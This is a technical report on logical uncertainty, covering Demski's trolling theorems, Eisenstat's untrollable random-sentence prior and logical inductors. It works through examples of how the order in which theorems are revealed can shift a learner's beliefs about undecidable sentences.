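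But the protection can't extend to every undecidable sentence. If the learner eventually ruled out either a proof or a refutation of each sentence, we could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by waiting to see which one it ruled out, which no algorithm can do. Demski later cited the trolling theorem in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* as one of his reasons for doubting the approach, and concluded that a good response to proofs need not be a Bayesian update.

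### Does it matter what anyone believes about undecidable sentences?

Demski considers the objection that none of this matters much, since belief in every sentence that PA settles converges to the right answer anyway.

He replies that a teacher can distort beliefs about decidable sentences in the same way before those sentences are settled. The halving step requires only that belief in x be strictly between 0 and 1, so x could itself be a theorem. A teacher could push belief in such a theorem down to 1/1025 and then delay revealing it, since a thorough teacher must reveal it eventually but has no deadline. A learner that bets according to its beliefs will meanwhile sell, for about a tenth of a cent each, tickets that pay a dollar if x is true. When the teacher reveals x, the learner loses nearly a dollar on every ticket.

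This answer is convincing for any learner that has to act before all the proofs are in. It doesn't show that limiting beliefs about undecidable sentences matter for their own sake. But a learner can't set those sentences aside, because no program can recognise all of them. If one could, a search for a proof or refutation of any other sentence would always succeed, so theorems and refutable sentences would have a separator, which is impossible.

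Demski is less concerned about hostile teachers than about learners who mislead themselves. A learner with its own theorem-prover receives theorems in the order the prover finds them, which might be a bad order even though nobody chose it to mislead. A small calculation made for this report shows how this could happen. It uses seventeen theories, each stronger than the one before, and x is the claim that the ninth is consistent. PA proves that if any one of them is consistent, so is the next weaker one. The learner initially gives each theory a 1/2 probability of being consistent and treats the seventeen claims as independent.

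| Implications the prover has found | Belief in x |
|---|---|
| Those linking the ninth theory to the eight weaker ones | 1/10 |
| Those linking the ninth theory to the eight stronger ones | 9/10 |
| All sixteen | 1/2 |

If only the weaker theories are linked, ten combinations of true and false remain for those nine claims, all equally likely, and x is true in just one of them. If only the stronger theories are linked, x is true in nine out of ten. The learner would therefore become confident that x is false if the prover happened to work through the weaker half of the chain first, and confident that x is true if the prover happened to start with the stronger half.

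In this example, the learner recovers once the prover finds the other half. The trolling theorems show that under some orders the learner never recovers, but they do not show that an ordinary proof search produces such an order. Demski leaves open the possibility that beliefs converge for a large class of "good" orders.

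## Does order matter when beliefs come from randomly drawn sentences?

An alternative to looking for good orders is to change how the learner interprets what the teacher says. Sam Eisenstat found a way to do this that makes order irrelevant to the learner's final beliefs. His learner uses a random-sentence prior, which comes from drawing sentences at random and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept.

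A prior built from randomly drawn sentences also involves an order, because a sentence drawn early can exclude one drawn later. These draws are imaginary and only define the learner's starting probabilities, whereas the presentation order is the order in which a real teacher reveals theorems. Eisenstat's idea was to connect the two orders.

### Demski's random theories

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) defines a prior by building a theory one random sentence at a time:

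1. Generate a sentence by choosing its symbols at random. Every sentence has some chance of coming up, and long sentences are generally rarer than short ones.
2. Discard the sentence if it contradicts those already kept, and keep it otherwise.
3. Repeat forever.

The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the process keeps it. As long as the kept sentences don't contradict a sentence, each new draw has at least a fixed chance of producing it, so it will almost surely come up eventually. The process therefore keeps every truth of logic with probability 1. It also keeps exactly one of each sentence and its negation, and Demski proves that the resulting probabilities obey the usual laws.

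No program can carry out step 2 exactly, because it requires determining whether the sentences will ever lead to a contradiction in first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some" in which PA is written. Demski approximates the process by running it many times. Each run continues until it keeps either the sentence of interest or its negation, with a limited search for contradictions after each draw. Later runs search for longer, so undetected contradictions become rarer, and the share of runs that keep the sentence approaches its true probability. Nobody can tell how close the share is at any given time.

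The order of the draws affects these probabilities. In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Hahn (2013) gives an example of a problem he credits Paul Christiano with raising first. Suppose a learner is given 10^100 logically unrelated claims and learns that exactly 90% of them are true. One would expect it to give each claim a probability of about 0.9. But the process treats claims as fair coin tosses until it has marked 10^99 of them false, which takes about 2 × 10^99 draws. It tends to draw claims with short descriptions first, so those keep a probability of about 0.5.

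A smaller version, worked out here, has ten claims and starts from the statement that exactly nine of them are true. The first claim to be settled is false with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. All of this happens within the prior, before any teacher reveals a theorem.

### Does this prior give PA positive probability?

If a prior gives all the theorems of PA together a positive probability, their order can't affect the final beliefs of a learner who conditions exactly. Demski's paper doesn't calculate this probability. The paper's process starts with no axioms, so only truths of pure logic are certain. The value m = 1 given earlier for this prior is correct only if the process starts with PA's axioms.

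According to *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a later modification of the original process made it possible to give PA positive probability. The modified process, described in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, runs a universal program on random input and reads the output as a list of sentences, which may be infinite. It then keeps either the whole list or none of it. An input that makes the program list PA's axioms has some chance of coming up first, so PA gets a positive probability. The original process adds one sentence at a time, and no finite set of PA's axioms implies all the others.

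However, the original prior also gives PA positive probability, by an argument that is new here but uses a standard construction. Demski's language has an unlimited supply of spare symbols, one of which can express the relation "formula number n holds of the numbers in list k". A single sentence can state some basic arithmetic, the rules that this relation follows for "and", "not" and "every", and the claim that induction works for every formula the relation covers. This sentence implies every axiom of PA. It is also consistent, since it is true of the ordinary numbers when the spare symbol has its intended meaning. The process has a positive probability of drawing this sentence first, and PA is at least that probable.

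The argument depends on the spare symbols, because no consistent finite set of sentences that uses only the symbols of arithmetic implies all of PA. This doesn't by itself show that PA's probability would be zero without the spare symbols.

The learner can't calculate these probabilities to a known accuracy. A computable prior must give PA probability zero, so Eisenstat's learner needs some other protection.

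### Eisenstat's change

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Eisenstat's prior, which starts from a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive weight. As in Demski's process, sentences are drawn at random according to their weights. But the consistency test now detects only contradictions that follow from the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A program can run this test on any finite list of sentences by checking every combination of true and false.

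That change alone would leave the learner open to manipulation. The important change is that the learner treats the sequence of kept sentences as the sequence it will be told. When the teacher's nth announcement is s, the learner conditions on "the nth sentence in the sequence is s", and not just on s being true.

After any number of announcements, belief in x is therefore the chance that x comes up if the random drawing continues from the announced sentences. The learner can calculate this chance to any accuracy. At every step, at least one of x and not-x is still allowed, so each draw settles the question with probability at least c, the smaller of μ(x) and μ(not-x). The chance that x is still unsettled after k draws is therefore at most (1 − c)^k. For example, if both weights are 0.001, about 4,600 draws settle x with 99% probability. *Further Progress* attributes the prior's computability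 to this known time bound, whereas Demski's prior can only be approximated in the limit.

### Belief stays between two fixed bounds

If neither x nor not-x contradicts the announcements so far, then belief in x is at least μ(x) and at most 1 − μ(not-x).

To prove this, let Z be the total weight of the sentences that are consistent with the announcements. The next sentence in the learner's imagined sequence is x with probability μ(x)/Z, which is at least μ(x) because Z is at most 1. Belief in x can't be lower than the chance that x comes next, so it is also at least μ(x). The same argument shows that belief in not-x is at least μ(not-x). The two beliefs add up to 1, so belief in x is at most 1 − μ(not-x).

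Hahn reports that participants in a 2013 workshop wanted a similar lower bound for priors, under which any sentence x that logic doesn't rule out should have a probability of at least 2 to the power of minus its length. Demski's prior meets such a condition at the start, but ordinary conditioning can then lower a probability below the bound. With Eisenstat's update, the bound still holds after every announcement that leaves x undecided.

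### An example with two orders

In a small example language, μ gives weight to only five sentences: 0.2 to a, 0.2 to not-a, 0.1 to b, 0.4 to not-b, and 0.1 to "a implies b". Both b and "a implies b" are theorems, while a is undecidable.

If the teacher first announces "a implies b", the next new sentence in the learner's imagined sequence is one of the other four, whose weights add up to 0.9:

- If a comes up, a is true.
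- If not-a comes up, a is false.
- If b comes up, a and not-a remain equally likely, so a has probability 0.5.
- If not-b comes up, a must be false, because a implies b.

Belief in a is therefore (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 0.9, or about 0.278. If the teacher then announces b, belief in a rises to 0.5. If the teacher had announced b first, belief in a would have gone to 0.5 and stayed there, because "a implies b" follows from b.

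The starting belief also depends on what happens if not-b is drawn first. Then a has weight 0.2, not-a has 0.2, and "a implies b", which would now rule out a, has 0.1, so a comes out true with probability 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Averaging over all five possible first draws gives a starting belief in a of 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.278, or about 0.438.

The last column below, calculated for comparison, shows a learner with the same prior who conditions only on the announced sentences being true.

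| Announced so far | Eisenstat's update | Ordinary conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| "a implies b" | 0.278 | 0.204 |
| "a implies b", then b | 0.5 | 0.591 |
| b alone | 0.5 | 0.591 |

Both learners' beliefs fall and then recover, and the order doesn't change either learner's final belief. With only five sentences, the teacher soon runs out of theorems. The two kinds of update differ in a more important way when the theorems never run out.

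### Why the manipulation theorem does not apply

Over the full language of arithmetic, Eisenstat's prior is computable and propositionally coherent, and it gives every theorem positive probability, so it meets the conditions of Theorem 3 in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. If the learner conditioned only on the truth of what it heard, a teacher could push its belief in an undecidable sentence arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The learner avoids this only by conditioning on the announcements themselves.

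The theorem depends on each "x implies t" multiplying the odds on x by P(t | x). This holds for an ordinary learner because it discards only the cases in which x is true and t is false. When Eisenstat's learner hears "x implies t" first, it also discards every imagined sequence that starts with a different sentence, even if "x implies t" comes up later in that sequence. Its new belief in x is the chance that x comes up when drawing continues from the announcements, and x always has at least a μ(x) chance of being drawn next.

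The same ten pushes that took an ordinary learner's belief in x from 1/2 to 1/1025 take Eisenstat's learner only from about 1/2 to about 0.26. The figures for Eisenstat's learner are new to this report. The teacher announces "x implies t₁" through "x implies t₁₀". In this example, μ gives weight 0.01 to each t and each not-t, 0.05 each to x and not-x, far smaller weights to the implications, and the rest to unrelated sentences. For x to come out true, it has to be drawn before not-x and before any not-t that becomes part of the sequence. Once x is drawn, it makes all ten t's true, so the learner does not need all ten coins to land heads before x can be true.

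This protection depends on the learner's false assumption that it will eventually be told whether each sentence is true. An honest teacher of PA never announces an undecidable sentence or its negation. In the example, the learner initially assigned a probability of less than 1 in 10^45 to hearing a thousand announcements with neither x nor not-x among them. After hearing them, it still gives x at least a 5% chance of being announced next, and it has no way to notice that the teacher is leaving out both sentences.

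Eisenstat's learner acts as if whether each implication holds were still being decided at random, which also conflicts with how people usually think about mathematics. We tend to assume that the axioms already fix which implications hold, so each new consequence of a conjecture gives us another chance to refute it.

### Why belief converges to the same value in every order

A belief that stays within bounds could still move between them forever, so convergence needs its own proof. The proof below follows a reader's comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician*, with some steps filled in. The comment's argument is easier to check than the post's own.

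Take an undecidable sentence x and a small margin ε. Because the weights add up to 1, we can choose a finite set Φ of sentences that includes x, such that the sentences outside Φ have a total weight below ε × μ(x). For example, if x has weight 0.001 and ε is 0.01, that total must be below 0.00001.

Now imagine the stream of random sentences before the consistency test, including those that the process will discard. Let δ be the total weight outside Φ. Then x appears in this stream before anything outside Φ with probability

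μ(x) / (μ(x) + δ) > 1 / (1 + ε) > 1 − ε.

When x appears, the process keeps it unless the announcements and the sentences kept so far already imply not-x. In nearly all streams, every draw up to that point has come from Φ, so whether x comes out true depends only on those draws and on what the announcements imply about Φ.

If Φ contains k sentences, there are 2^k ways to label them true or false. Announcements can rule out labellings but never restore them, so after some point no more are ruled out. From then on, new announcements can affect x only in streams where a sentence outside Φ appears before x. These streams have total probability below ε, so belief in x never again moves by as much as ε. The argument works for any ε, so belief in x converges.

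The same argument shows that order doesn't matter. If the announcements together rule out a labelling, then finitely many of them already do, by a standard result in logic called compactness. Every order eventually includes those announcements. Two teachers who eventually announce the same sentences therefore rule out the same labellings of Φ, and their learners' beliefs end up arbitrarily close to each other, so belief in x settles in the sense used earlier.

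A thorough teacher of PA therefore always leads the learner to the same limiting beliefs. These beliefs are coherent and assign 1 to every theorem. The limiting belief in an undecidable x lies between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not-x), so the teacher cannot steer it to 0 or 1. But no program can calculate, for every sentence and margin, how many theorems are enough to bring the belief within that margin of its limit. Such a program would let us calculate the limiting beliefs, and no program can calculate a coherent assignment.

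The proof needs a consistency test that ignores the order of the sentences. *Further Progress* proposes a more flexible learner that also draws random programs, each of which accepts or rejects lists of sentences. The learner comes to rely on the programs that have fitted the announcements so far, which could let it discover patterns beyond the rules for "and", "or" and "not". But some of these programs can be sensitive to order, so the proof of order-independence does not cover this learner. The post gives only informal arguments for the learner's other expected properties.

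### Most beliefs can still swing widely

One commenter objected that Eisenstat's prior still allows a weaker kind of manipulation. The weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more, and all but finitely many fall below any given positive threshold. For sentences with very small weights, the bounds allow belief to go almost all the way to 0 and to 1.

The ten pushes show that this can happen. The third row of the table uses the same μ as the second, except that x and not-x each have a weight of one in a million. The implications again have far smaller weights than x.

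| Learner | At the start | After ten "x implies t" | After the ten t's as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditioning | 1/2 | 1/1025 | 1/2 |
| Eisenstat's update, μ(x) = 0.05 | 1/2 | about 0.26 | 1/2 |
| Eisenstat's update, μ(x) = 0.000001 | 1/2 | about 0.0005 | 1/2 |

When x is this obscure, the learner expects all ten t's to come out true or false long before x comes up. It again treats x as if ten coins had to land heads first, so Eisenstat's update gives it almost no protection. After revealing the t's, the teacher can use ten other theorems to raise the learner's belief to about 0.9995.

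The commenter added that no natural line separates the protected sentences from the others. PA has many infinite families of sentences that seem essentially alike, such as the same claim made about 1, 2, 3 and so on. Only finitely many members of each family can have weights above a given threshold, and it is hard to see why those should be treated better than the rest.

After the teacher announces that y implies x, drawing y also guarantees x, so belief in x is at least μ(x) + μ(y) as long as both are open. A short sentence can therefore raise the lower bound for an obscure sentence that it implies. But the teacher may delay the announcement arbitrarily long.

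The convergence proof at least limits the number of swings. Belief in x can change by ε or more only if the teacher rules out at least one labelling of Φ. If Φ contains k sentences, it has 2^k labellings, and one must remain, so no teacher can cause more than 2^k − 1 successive changes of that size. An ordinary learner has no such limit. But for an obscure sentence, Φ may have to contain an enormous number of sentences, and the limit grows exponentially with that number. Knowing that its beliefs will eventually settle is little help to a learner who has to act before they do.

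### Withholding theorems

The limit depends on which sentences the teacher eventually announces, but not on the order of the announcements. An honest teacher can therefore change the limit by leaving out some theorems.

In the example with five sentences, a thorough teacher always brings belief in a to 0.5. A teacher who announces "a implies b" but never b leaves belief in a at 0.278 forever and belief in b at about 0.378, even though b is a theorem. The ten pushes can also become permanent. If the teacher announces only the implications, and never t₁ to t₁₀ or anything that would settle them, belief in x stays at 0.26, or at 0.0005 if x is obscure.

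A teacher who announces b can leave out "a implies b" without changing the learner's beliefs, because the learner's consistency test already accounts for it. In general, the learner's beliefs depend only on what follows from the announcements by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A teacher could therefore announce "t and t" instead of a theorem t, with the same effect.

At any finite time, the learner can't tell whether the teacher is withholding b or just hasn't reached it yet. The learner's belief in a is 0.278 either way, and it stays there as long as the teacher reveals only theorems unrelated to a or b.

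## How do a logical inductor's final beliefs depend on the process that feeds it theorems?

A logical inductor ends up with the same beliefs about every sentence that PA settles, whatever process feeds it the theorems. Its final beliefs about undecidable sentences can depend on the process, even though they converge under every order. This is impossible for a learner that conditions on the theorems it hears, because if two orders lead it to different limits, some third order leads it to no limit. That argument assumes that the learner's beliefs depend only on which theorems it has heard. It doesn't apply to a logical inductor, whose beliefs are prices in an imaginary market and can depend on the market's whole history.

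### Prices, traders and exploitation

A deductive process, which must be the output of a program, supplies the learner with theorems. Each day the learner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and has to buy and sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents expresses a belief of 0.7.

A trader is a program that places orders each day, such as "buy four shares of this sentence and sell three of that one". The orders can depend on the date and on past and present prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

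Shares of an undecidable sentence never pay out, so Garrabrant and colleagues measure a trader's success by the value of its holdings in every plausible world, not by its cash alone. A plausible world assigns true or false to every sentence, respects "and", "or" and "not", and makes every theorem revealed so far true. A trader exploits the market if its losses in plausible worlds never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

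Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the process reveals this theorem on day 10, the trader exploits the market, because it never has more than $5 at risk and from then on gains 50 cents a day without risk.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the process never settles. In an example from the same paper, PA proves "a or b" but proves neither a nor b. A trader buys ten shares of a at 20 cents and ten shares of b at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process reveals "a or b", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

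The definition refers to one particular process, so the same trades can count as exploitation under one process but not under another. In an example made up for this report, a trader buys one share of a new theorem every day at 50 cents. If the process reveals each theorem the day after the purchase, only one purchase is unconfirmed at a time, and the trader's gains grow without limit. If a slower process reveals the theorem bought on day n only on day 3n, then by day 300 the trader has spent $150 and the process has confirmed only 100 of its 300 shares. The trader has lost $50 in the worst plausible world, and that loss keeps growing, so it no longer exploits the market. A trader that waits for each share to pay before buying the next would exploit these prices under both processes.

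### Prices cannot swing forever

A Bayesian learner's belief can oscillate forever, and cousin_it gives a simple example in the comments on *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (2018). A learner observes an endless sequence of binary digits and starts with two equally likely hypotheses. One is that every even-numbered digit is 0 and the odd-numbered digits are random. The other is the reverse. Every digit turns out to be 0. Each odd-numbered digit doubles the odds on the second hypothesis, and each even-numbered digit doubles the odds on the first, so belief in the first hypothesis alternates between 1/2 and 1/3.

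If these beliefs were market prices, a trader could keep buying shares at 33 cents and selling them at 50 cents forever. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same idea to prove that a logical inductor's prices always converge.

Suppose a sentence's price falls below 40 cents infinitely often and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. The trader in the convergence proof starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents, and owns a full share whenever it is below 40. It starts selling when the price rises above 55 cents, and owns nothing whenever it is above 60. Each full swing earns the trader at least 10 cents. It never owns more than one share, so it always risks less than 50 cents, while its profits grow without limit. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price can't keep swinging this way.

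The trader has to buy and sell gradually because the definition of a trader requires orders to vary continuously with prices. Otherwise a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price, and no price would stop it from trading. The limit of one share matters because a trader that bought 10 shares on the first swing, 100 on the second, 1,000 on the third and so on would profit from each swing, but its possible losses would have no limit.

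With this strategy, the trader profits from price movements alone, whatever the theorems are, so prices converge under every deductive process, including one designed to mislead. A teacher therefore cannot make a logical inductor's belief swing forever, although this is possible with a learner who conditions using a computable prior.

### Where all the limits agree

If PA proves t, the price of t must converge to $1. If it converged to 90 cents, a trader could wait until the process had revealed t and the price was close to its limit, and then buy a share every day for a sure profit of about 10 cents each. Similarly, the price of a refutable sentence must converge to $0.

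The same method works for combinations of sentences. If PA proves that a and b are not both true, the limiting price of "a or b" must equal the sum of the limiting prices of a and b. Otherwise a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive side every day, and keep the difference, because the two sides have equal value in every plausible world once the process has revealed enough theorems.

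If the process is thorough, these facts and Gaifman's theorem imply that the limiting prices are a weighting of the completions of PA. Any two logical inductors over PA therefore agree in the limit about every sentence that PA proves or disproves, whatever order their theorems came in.

For an undecidable sentence x, coherence fixes only how the limit of the inductor's probability for x relates to the limits for other sentences. The limit for x must also lie strictly between 0 and 1, but that still allows a wide range of values, and the order of the theorems can affect which one the inductor reaches.

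In the original post, cousin_it didn't want probabilities to converge for sentences like the consistency of PA, because many of them are "basically hallucinations". A logical inductor's probabilities converge even on these sentences, because otherwise a trader could profit from the swings without knowing whether PA settles the sentence.

### Reordering finitely many days

Suppose two deductive processes reveal the same theorems in different orders for the first million days, have revealed the same set by the end of day one million, and are identical from then on. Any market that is a logical inductor over one process is also a logical inductor over the other. The proof, which is new here, only requires checking when a trader's possible gains or losses can become unbounded.

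By day one million, a trader has bought and sold only finitely many shares, each worth between $0 and $1, so its gains and losses up to that day stay within some fixed range in every world, plausible or not. Reordering the early theorems changes which worlds are plausible on those days, but after day one million the plausible worlds are the same for both processes. The reordering therefore can't change whether the trader's gains or losses are bounded over all time, so the trader exploits the market under both processes or under neither.

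Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is a logical inductor. So a market's status as a logical inductor doesn't depend on changes to the theorems or prices that are confined to a finite opening period.

The proof does not cover processes that differ forever, because there is then no last day on which the plausible worlds differ. It also does not show how reordering the theorems affects a particular algorithm's prices. One fixed sequence of prices can pass the test under both processes, but an algorithm that takes the process as an input may produce a different sequence for each.

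### How LIA combines its traders

LIA, the algorithm in *Logical Induction*, takes any deductive process as input and produces a logical inductor over it. It simulates traders and sets prices that leave them almost nothing to gain.

LIA first lists all efficient traders by going through every pair of a program and a time limit polynomial in the day number. Each pair defines a trader. If the program produces a valid set of orders within the limit, LIA uses them. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day. Trader k joins the market on day k.

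LIA doesn't know how much each trader might lose, so it runs many copies of each one, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has its orders multiplied by a fixed weight of

2^(−k−b).

The weights of all the copies of trader k add up to 2^(−k), and the weights across all traders add up to 1. If a copy's losses reach its budget in any world that is plausible at the time, LIA shuts that copy down permanently. Until then, LIA scales down any order that could take the copy over budget. These rules limit the combined losses of all the copies to $2.

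On day n, LIA adds up all these orders and searches a list of possible prices for the first set at which the combined order could gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the search will succeed. The total gain over all days is therefore less than $1. If some efficient trader could exploit these prices, one of its copies would have unlimited gains, and a fixed fraction of those gains would eventually exceed everything the other copies could lose. The combined gain would then be unlimited, contradicting the $1 limit.

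The revealed theorems affect this calculation only through the budgets. Once the process reveals t, buying t carries no risk, so budgets no longer limit the traders that want to buy it, and their orders push the price up without LIA setting it to $1.

The budget rule can give early theorems lasting effects. In an example worked out for this report, trader 10 joins the market on day 10 and buys two shares of t at 50 cents each. We compare two processes that differ only in when they reveal t. The first has revealed it by day 10, and the second reveals it on day 11. Under the first process, t is true in every plausible world, so the trader has gained $1. Under the second, t is still false in some plausible worlds, where the trader has lost $1. This loss uses up the budget of the copy limited to $1, which had half of trader 10's total weight. LIA shuts that copy down permanently, even though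 the process reveals t the next day and the purchase turns out to be good.

A one-day delay has therefore permanently changed the mixture of traders that LIA uses to set prices. By the argument about finitely many days, both price sequences are logical inductors over both processes, but that argument does not imply that their limits for undecidable sentences are equal.

The teacher can also respond to LIA's prices. LIA calculates the prices for day n from only the theorems revealed up to day n, so the teacher can look at them before choosing the theorems for day n+1. If the teacher is a program, the list of theorems is still computable, so the convergence theorem applies. Even if such a teacher tries forever to push belief in x down and up again, the belief will eventually stop moving by more than 0.01. This extension is also new in this report.

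### A market where order washes out

In some markets, the order in which theorems are revealed does not affect the final prices. In this small example, invented for this report, x is undecidable, t₁ and t₂ are theorems, and the only two bettors have $1 each.

| Bettor | Probability of x | Probability of t₁ | Probability of t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each bettor treats the three sentences as independent. The price of a sentence is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth, so all three prices start at 0.5. Each bettor stakes its money in line with its beliefs, so when a theorem comes out, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability it gave the theorem, divided by the market price.

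If t₁ comes out first, A's dollar grows to 0.8/0.5, or $1.60, and B's shrinks to $0.40. A now has four-fifths of the money, so the price of x rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The price of t₂ is now 0.32. When t₂ comes out, A's wealth is multiplied by 0.2/0.32 and B's by 0.8/0.32, which brings both back to $1, and the price of x returns to 0.5.

In the other order, the price of x first falls to 0.32 and then returns to 0.5. The order doesn't affect the final price because each bettor's share of the money depends only on the product of the probabilities it gave to the theorems, which is the same in any order. A Bayesian who started out thinking A and B were equally likely to be right would have the same beliefs, with each bettor's share of the money as the probability that this bettor is right.

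### A trader that remembers the order

A third bettor, C, also starts with $1. C gives t₁ and t₂ a probability of 0.5 each. It gives x a probability of 0.5 until one of the theorems is revealed. From then on, it gives x a probability of 0.8 if t₁ was revealed first, or 0.2 if t₂ was.

| Theorems revealed | Price of x with A and B | Price of x with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
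| t₁ | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| t₂ | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| t₁, then t₂ | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| t₂, then t₁ | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The same two theorems now lead to different final prices. C ends up with about $1.32 of the $3 in either order, but its opinion of x depends on which theorem comes first. If the remaining theorems have nothing to do with x and all three bettors predict them equally well, the prices of 0.63 and 0.37 are permanent.

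C's rule may be arbitrary, but C never loses money on the probability it gives x, because no theorem ever settles x. Its influence comes from its bets on t₁ and t₂, where it did better overall than A or B, each of which gave one of the two theorems a probability of only 0.2.

In reply to cousin_it, Scott Garrabrant describes a similar problem for Bayesian mixtures, in which a hypothesis gains trust on one topic and then misleads the learner on another. Suppose all the even-numbered digits of a sequence are 1 and the odd-numbered ones follow no computable rule. A hypothesis that predicts the odd-numbered digits correctly will gain the learner's trust, and can then give the next even-numbered digit a 90% chance of being 0. It loses some trust when that digit turns out to be 1, but it can regain this on the odd-numbered digits and repeat the process. In a logical inductor, a trader that bets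 only on the even-numbered digits can profit from every such mistake, so the market still learns the pattern. This defence works because the digits are eventually revealed, but the truth value of x never is, so a bet that corrects C never pays out.

LIA's list of traders includes some that resemble C. A trader doesn't receive the theorems directly, but it can often infer their order from past prices, for example by checking which of t₁ and t₂ first traded close to $1. The list also includes mirror images of C, which support x if t₂ came first and oppose it if t₁ did. In the small market, adding one mirror image with the same starting wealth as C would bring the final price back to 0.5 in both orders. LIA's weights halve with each step down the list, so there is no general reason to expect such pairs to cancel. The example shows how order can matter, but it doesn't prove that LIA's limit for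 any particular x differs between two particular orders.

### Traders, weights and fixed points

In the same discussion, cousin_it asked for a simple description of how logical induction departs from Bayesian reasoning, such as "it's like a prior but the result also depends on ordering of input facts". Garrabrant answered "Not really." He added that one can generalise the method to other collections of hypotheses and apply it to sequences of digits instead of logic, but not much more than that. His answer was about whether a simple description exists, so it doesn't imply that order is irrelevant.

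Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, wrote that logical induction depends, more or less, on a collection of traders and a "prior" over them. It isn't a true prior, because several traders may be needed to understand the same environment, whereas a Bayesian prior is spread over competing hypotheses, only one of which is correct. She added that the choice of prices is ambiguous, because there may be several fixed points (sets of prices that leave the traders with nothing to gain).

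Fixed points can be far apart, as an example made up for this report shows. Suppose a market has one sentence and one trader, who buys p − 1/2 shares when the price is p, or sells shares if this number is negative. At a price of 1/2, the trader doesn't trade. At $1, it buys half a share but can't gain, because a share is never worth more than $1. At $0, it sells half a share for nothing, so it can't gain either. All three prices are therefore fixed points. LIA picks the first acceptable price its search finds, so a different search order could produce a different belief.

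LIA also takes the deductive process as an input, though it is not on Kosoy's list. To isolate the effect of presentation order, one therefore has to change only this process and keep the list of traders, their weights and the search for prices the same. Garrabrant and colleagues leave some of these details open. They note that LIA's running time depends heavily on how one lists the traders and the possible prices, and its limits for undecidable sentences may depend on the same choices. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, they call the way their algorithm updates its beliefs "not very transparent".

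Running LIA under two orders and comparing the prices of x would not show whether the limits differ, because a gap between the prices after a million days might be permanent or might still close. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. For theorems we at least know that the limit is $1, but for undecidable sentences we have no known value to compare the price with.

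## How far can a choice of proof order move a logical inductor?

It is unknown whether two orders of PA's theorems ever lead LIA to different limits for the same undecidable sentence. But LIA's rules keep those limits within a certain range whatever the order. The effect of order is easier to establish for other logical inductors.

### No order leads to certainty

With the right order of theorems, a teacher can make a conditioning learner's belief in an undecidable sentence x converge to 0 or to 1, but no order can do this to a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with a trader that buys one share of x when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, a third below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader never spends more than $1 in total. If the price converged to 0, it would buy an unlimited number of shares. The theorems never refute x, so there would always be a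 plausible world in which each share was worth $1, and the trader would exploit the market. A similar trader in shares of not-x keeps the price of x from converging to 1.

This argument shows that the learner's belief has a limit above 0 for every order, but it doesn't give a single positive lower bound that holds for all orders. There are infinitely many orders, and their limits might include 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on. If so, a teacher could bring the limiting belief as close to 0 as desired by choosing the right order.

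The same paper has a more quantitative result, which it calls the Occam bounds. Let κ(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, in a fixed programming language where no program is the beginning of another. For any logical inductor, there is a positive constant c such that, if PA does not refute x, the limiting belief in x is at least

c × 2^(−κ(x)).

If PA does not disprove a sentence x, a logical inductor's probability for x converges to a limit of at least C·2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest description of x and C is a positive constant that does not depend on x. If PA does not prove x, the limit is at most 1 minus that amount. The bounds therefore keep the limit further from 0 and 1 for sentences with short descriptions.

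The theorem provides a constant for each logical inductor separately. Its proof assumes that no constant works and constructs a trader that exploits the prices, so it gives no value for c. It also gives no reason to think that an algorithm would have the same constant under two different orders. LIA has a constant that covers every order, but some algorithms do not, as an example below shows.

### A floor for LIA

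The following derivation is new to this report, but its constants come from the construction of LIA. LIA works with any list that includes every efficient trader, so its designer can put any efficient trader in tenth place. Suppose the tenth trader starts on day 10 and buys shares of x whenever the price is below 1/6145 of a dollar, or about a sixtieth of a cent. It stops when it owns 6,145 shares, so it never spends more than $1.

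LIA's accounting, described earlier, limits how much this trader can gain. After weighting, all the traders' copies together gain less than $1, and their losses add up to at most $2. The tenth trader's copy with a $1 budget has weight 2^(−10−1), or 1/2048.

This copy's weighted gain is therefore less than $3, since it can't exceed the combined gain plus whatever the other copies lose. Its gain before weighting is less than 3 × 2048, or $6,144. But 6,145 shares that cost at most $1 in total would bring a gain of at least $6,144 in any world where x is true. The price of x can therefore never be low enough for the trader to complete its purchase, so it stays at or above 1/6145. (Traders have to phase in their orders gradually, but the $2 figure also counts this copy's own possible loss, which leaves just enough slack.)

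For trader k and a budget of b dollars, the same calculation gives a floor of

1 / (1 + 3 × 2^(k+b)).

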